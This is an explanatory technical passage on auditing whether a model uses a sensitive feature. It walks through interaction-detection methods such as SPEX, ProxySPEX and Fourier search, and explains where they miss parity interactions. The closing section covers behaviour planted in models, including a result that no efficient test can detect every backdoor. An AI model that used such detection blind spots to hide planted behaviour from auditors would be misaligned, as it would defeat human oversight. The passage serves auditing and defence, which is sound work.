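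Computing the Fourier coefficients first and converting them to Möbius coefficients doesn't remove the noise. The Möbius coefficient of the full ten-feature set is 1,024 times its Fourier coefficient, so an error of 0.0003 becomes 0.32 again. Starting with the Fourier coefficients helps only if the auditor can discard most of the small ones before converting, which requires the function to have few large ones.

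### The sparse Möbius transform

If only K Möbius coefficients matter and K is small, an auditor can avoid running the model on every set. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, propose a method that works roughly as follows:

1. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** In the simplest version, the auditor chooses b features and always keeps the others. She evaluates v for the 2^b combinations of the chosen features and transforms this small table. Each result is the sum of all the original coefficients whose sets contain one particular combination of the chosen features.
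2. **Look for bins with a single coefficient.** She repeats the calculation with another feature always removed. A coefficient disappears if its set contains that feature and stays the same otherwise. If a bin contains one coefficient, its sum therefore either stays the same or drops to zero each time, and the drops reveal which features are in the set.
3. **Subtract what she has found.** She repeats the process with different bins. A coefficient identified in one arrangement can be subtracted in the others, which often leaves further bins with a single coefficient.

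Removing n features one at a time takes n repetitions. If no interaction has more than t features, removing features in carefully chosen groups takes only about t log n repetitions. The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples.

The total is on the order of Kt log n evaluations. With 1,000 features and 100 interactions of at most five features each, that is about 5,000 times a constant, far fewer than 2^1000.

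The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The sets with nonzero coefficients must be spread at random, and the probability of success approaches 1 only as the number of features grows. If the values are noisy, the proof also requires the nonzero coefficients to be equally large. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions in real text are correlated, since words that interact strongly in pairs are likely to appear together in triples too.

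To check whether real models have few interactions, they computed full transforms for three models with about 20 features each, on breast cancer, film reviews and multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough for an R² close to 1, but that is still far more than anyone would read. As before, a high R² doesn't show that the remaining coefficients are irrelevant to an audit.

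*Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2025) also estimates a Möbius representation in polynomial time and uses it to find significant high-order interactions. No polynomial-time method can work for every function, because there are exponentially many coefficients and any of them could be the important one.

### SPEX

Noise turned out to be a serious obstacle for the sparse Möbius transform. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a paper by much of the same team, say that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for large Fourier coefficients instead:

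1. It evaluates the model on 256 designed masks, which specify the features to keep and the features to hide. A Fourier transform of the results puts the coefficients into 256 bins.
2. It repeats these evaluations after switching a fixed group of features to the opposite state in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of those features, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.
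3. If one coefficient dominates a bin, the pattern of signs identifies its set. The groups come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in data transmission, so SPEX can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. It uses three different arrangements of bins, subtracts the coefficients it has identified, and looks again.

SPEX uses about 3 × 256 × t × log₂ n evaluations for each explained input, where n is the number of features and t is roughly the largest order that SPEX can identify reliably. The experiments use t = 5. With 1,000 features, that is about 38,000 evaluations per input.

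SPEX can find a pure five-way parity against a single baseline, because the parity has only one Fourier coefficient and SPEX doesn't need lower-order terms to find it. For a seven-way parity, the auditor would have to raise t. Interactions that spread over many small coefficients are harder to find, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse.

In tests on film reviews and two question-answering data sets, SPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. In one case study, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to an altered trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that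 the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

They also report that SPEX recovers the sentences that people marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, credits SPEX with better predictions but questions this comparison, because the human annotations were a flat set, whereas SPEX reports logical interactions. Agreement on which sentences matter therefore doesn't confirm how they combine, which is what an auditor would use SPEX to find out.

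### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

Tens of thousands of evaluations per input are too many for a large language model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many to predict the outputs equally well. It works in four steps:

1. Hide random selections of features and record the model's outputs.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the selection. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
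3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

The savings depend on a hierarchy among the interactions. Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, using DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP for the images. They ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9 and listed the sets of features with the strongest coefficients. For each set, they counted how many of the subsets missing exactly one feature were also on the list. The average share was consistently above 80%.

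The figure is inflated because the list also includes the constant term and single features. The constant automatically counts as 100%. A single feature's only immediate subset is the empty set (the constant term), so it also counts as 100% whenever the constant is on the list. A list of the constant, 90 single features and nine pairs would score at least 91% even if it included none of the features in those pairs.

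Butler and colleagues also calculated a stricter measure, the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list. This share fell somewhat as the list grew, but still supported a hierarchy. Both models are small by 2026 standards. Butler and colleagues used SPEX to find the interactions, with a limit of about five features per interaction, so the study provides little evidence about higher orders.

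*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides newer evidence that language models have few strong interactions. The strongest 3% or 5% of interactions closely reproduced the models' outputs for all masked versions of a prompt. The paper treats most of the others as noise, which creates the same problem for an auditor as the 5% threshold that Ren and colleagues used.

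### How boosted trees miss a parity

A pure parity has no strong subsets, so it breaks the hierarchy assumption completely. Suppose the output depends on a parity of five features among 100, with a single baseline. As with the three-bit group label, a tree that splits on one feature at a time has no basis for choosing a relevant feature first, and its predictions improve only once it has split on all five.

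Until then, the tree's splits depend only on random variation in the sample. If the tree effectively picks its first four features at random, the chance that all four are relevant is about 1 in 784,000.

The depth of the trees also limits the order of the interactions they can represent. Butler and colleagues tune ProxySPEX with maximum depths of three, five and unlimited. A tree of depth three uses at most three features on any path, so even the sum of thousands of such trees can't contain a five-way interaction.

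Butler and colleagues tested this weakness with a function made of ten random five-way parities and no lower-order terms. Boosted trees performed worse on it than on hierarchical functions. Butler and colleagues warn that when the trees predict the model's output poorly, the interactions found with them may not represent the model's reasoning.

The auditor can check the trees' predictions on new masks. A low R² would show that the trees had missed a large parity, but a small one could remain hidden. If she cares about only one feature, training the trees on the difference between v(S) with that feature and v(S) without it is better, because all the interactions that don't involve the feature cancel out. If any difference is nonzero, the model uses the feature in some masked input, even if the trees don't identify which other features are involved.

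### Newer methods from 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also trains trees to imitate the model but calculates the interaction scores more efficiently. It can then correct these scores by estimating the interaction scores of the trees' error (the model's output minus the trees' prediction) and adding them. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX.

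The correction works well for single features but often makes high-order scores worse, because its variance can grow with n^(k−1) for interactions of order k among n features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than n^(k−1). For five-way interactions among 30 features, the second condition requires far more than 810,000 evaluations.

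Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives a set of features a score of exactly zero if they never appear together on a root-to-leaf path in any tree. This speeds up the calculation but adds another way to get a misleading zero, because the trees may have missed an interaction that the model uses. The auditor should therefore ask whether the score includes a correction and how well the trees predict the model's output.

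Erginbas and colleagues return to the Möbius basis and choose each evaluation based on earlier results. Their method repeatedly splits the possible sets into groups, calculates the sum of the coefficients in each group, and discards any group whose sum is zero. It finds s coefficients of order at most d with about s × d × log(n/d) evaluations, up to a constant factor, and unlike the earlier sparse Möbius transform, it doesn't require the interactions to be spread at random.

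This is safe only if nonzero coefficients never cancel. Erginbas and colleagues argue that this is a mild assumption, because coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range almost never add up to exactly zero. But the models in this kind of audit often follow simple logical rules, and their coefficients can cancel. In the loan example, the coefficients are 1, 1 and −2, so the search would discard a group that contained all three. The coefficients of the two-of-four model also add up to zero. The cancellation that hides a feature from Shapley values can also hide it from this search.

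### Searching with free choice of queries

An auditor who can run the model on any input can find large Fourier coefficients of any order without assuming a hierarchy. Goldreich and Levin published the main idea in 1989 for cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour applied it to learning soon afterwards. O'Donnell's textbook covers the method in detail.

It applies to the model's decisions over all combinations of independent, evenly split yes-or-no features. If the decisions are coded as 1 and −1, the squares of all the Fourier coefficients add up to 1. At most 100 sets can therefore have a coefficient of 0.1 or more in size. The search for them goes as follows:

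1. Divide all the sets into those that contain the first feature and those that don't.
2. Estimate the weight of each group, which is the sum of its squared coefficients.
3. Discard any group with a weight clearly below 0.01, because it can't contain a coefficient as large as 0.1.
4. Divide the remaining groups by the second feature, then by the third, and so on. After the last feature, each remaining group is a single set.

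The auditor can estimate a group's weight without knowing the coefficients in it. Suppose she has already divided the sets by the first j features, and the group contains the sets that include exactly the features U among those j. She draws random values z for the other features, and two independent draws, y and y′, for the first j. She then runs the model on (y, z) and (y′, z) and calculates

f(y, z) × f(y′, z) × χ_U(y) × χ_U(y′),

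where χ_U is again the product of the bits in U. The average of this quantity over many draws is the group's weight. The two inputs must share the same z, which is why the method requires free choice of queries.

If the sensitive feature comes first in the search, the weight of the group that contains it equals the feature's influence. The first step therefore measures the same quantity as a flip test, and the auditor can stop if it is zero.

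The number of steps in the search grows only polynomially with the number of features and the inverse of the smallest coefficient of interest, whatever the order of the interaction. But estimating a weight to within about 0.0025 takes around 160,000 pairs of runs, and 20 features can require up to 4,000 such estimates. Running the model on all 1,048,576 possible inputs would then take fewer runs. With 200 features, running every input is impossible, but the search takes at most about ten times as many runs as it does with 20. The search needs far fewer runs when the model has only a few strong interactions.

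For a single pure parity, the auditor can skip the search and flip each feature once. Flipping any relevant feature reverses the output, so with 200 features, 200 flips identify the whole set. The full search becomes useful when several interactions overlap.

A search that finds every large coefficient can still miss a sensitive feature that the model uses only under rare conditions. In the 12-bit conjunction from the section on flip tests, the coefficients that involve the sensitive feature are so small that a search for coefficients above 0.1 would find none of them.

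### Learning from logged decisions

Even if the auditor has only a record of past inputs and decisions, she can find a parity with simple algebra when the decisions follow it exactly. She assigns each feature an unknown that is 1 if the parity includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each logged decision then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, with addition modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0).

Suppose there are three features, and the log contains these rows:

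| Features | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a₁ = 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | a₁ + a₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | a₂ + a₃ = 0 |

The solution is a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 1, so the parity uses the second and third features. With 20 evenly split, independent features, about 25 rows are usually enough to identify the parity. Real records contain fewer distinct combinations, so several answers may fit them.

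Errors make the problem much harder. If 10% of the recorded outputs are wrong at random, the chance that 20 equations are all correct is about 12%, so the auditor can try different groups of rows until one solution predicts the rest of the log well. With 1,000 features, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10^−46. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for this problem, called learning parity with noise, and some encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

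That hardness applies to parities that may include any number of features. If the auditor assumes that the parity uses five of 100 features, she can check all 75 million possibilities. With 10% noise, about 300 random rows would be enough to identify the right one. For five words among 1,000, there are about 8 trillion possibilities, and a full check requires a great deal of computation.

The same distinction helps explain why SPEX and ProxySPEX behave differently on parities. SPEX chooses its masks in related groups, so it can identify a parity from how the output changes between them. ProxySPEX can also query the model, but it makes little use of the freedom to choose its queries. It draws masks at random and passes the results to a learner that relies on lower-order effects.

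### Behaviour that somebody planted

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient general test can detect every behaviour a developer might plant in a model.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues described methods that can remove planted behaviour from a model without first finding it. One method requires the correct answers to be close to a function whose weight lies mainly in large Fourier coefficients. This requirement applies to the task, not the suspect model, so whoever planted the behaviour can't prevent the repair by choosing a different model. But if the correct answers in the lender's data depend on the sensitive feature, a repaired model may depend on it too, so the auditor still has to test for that.
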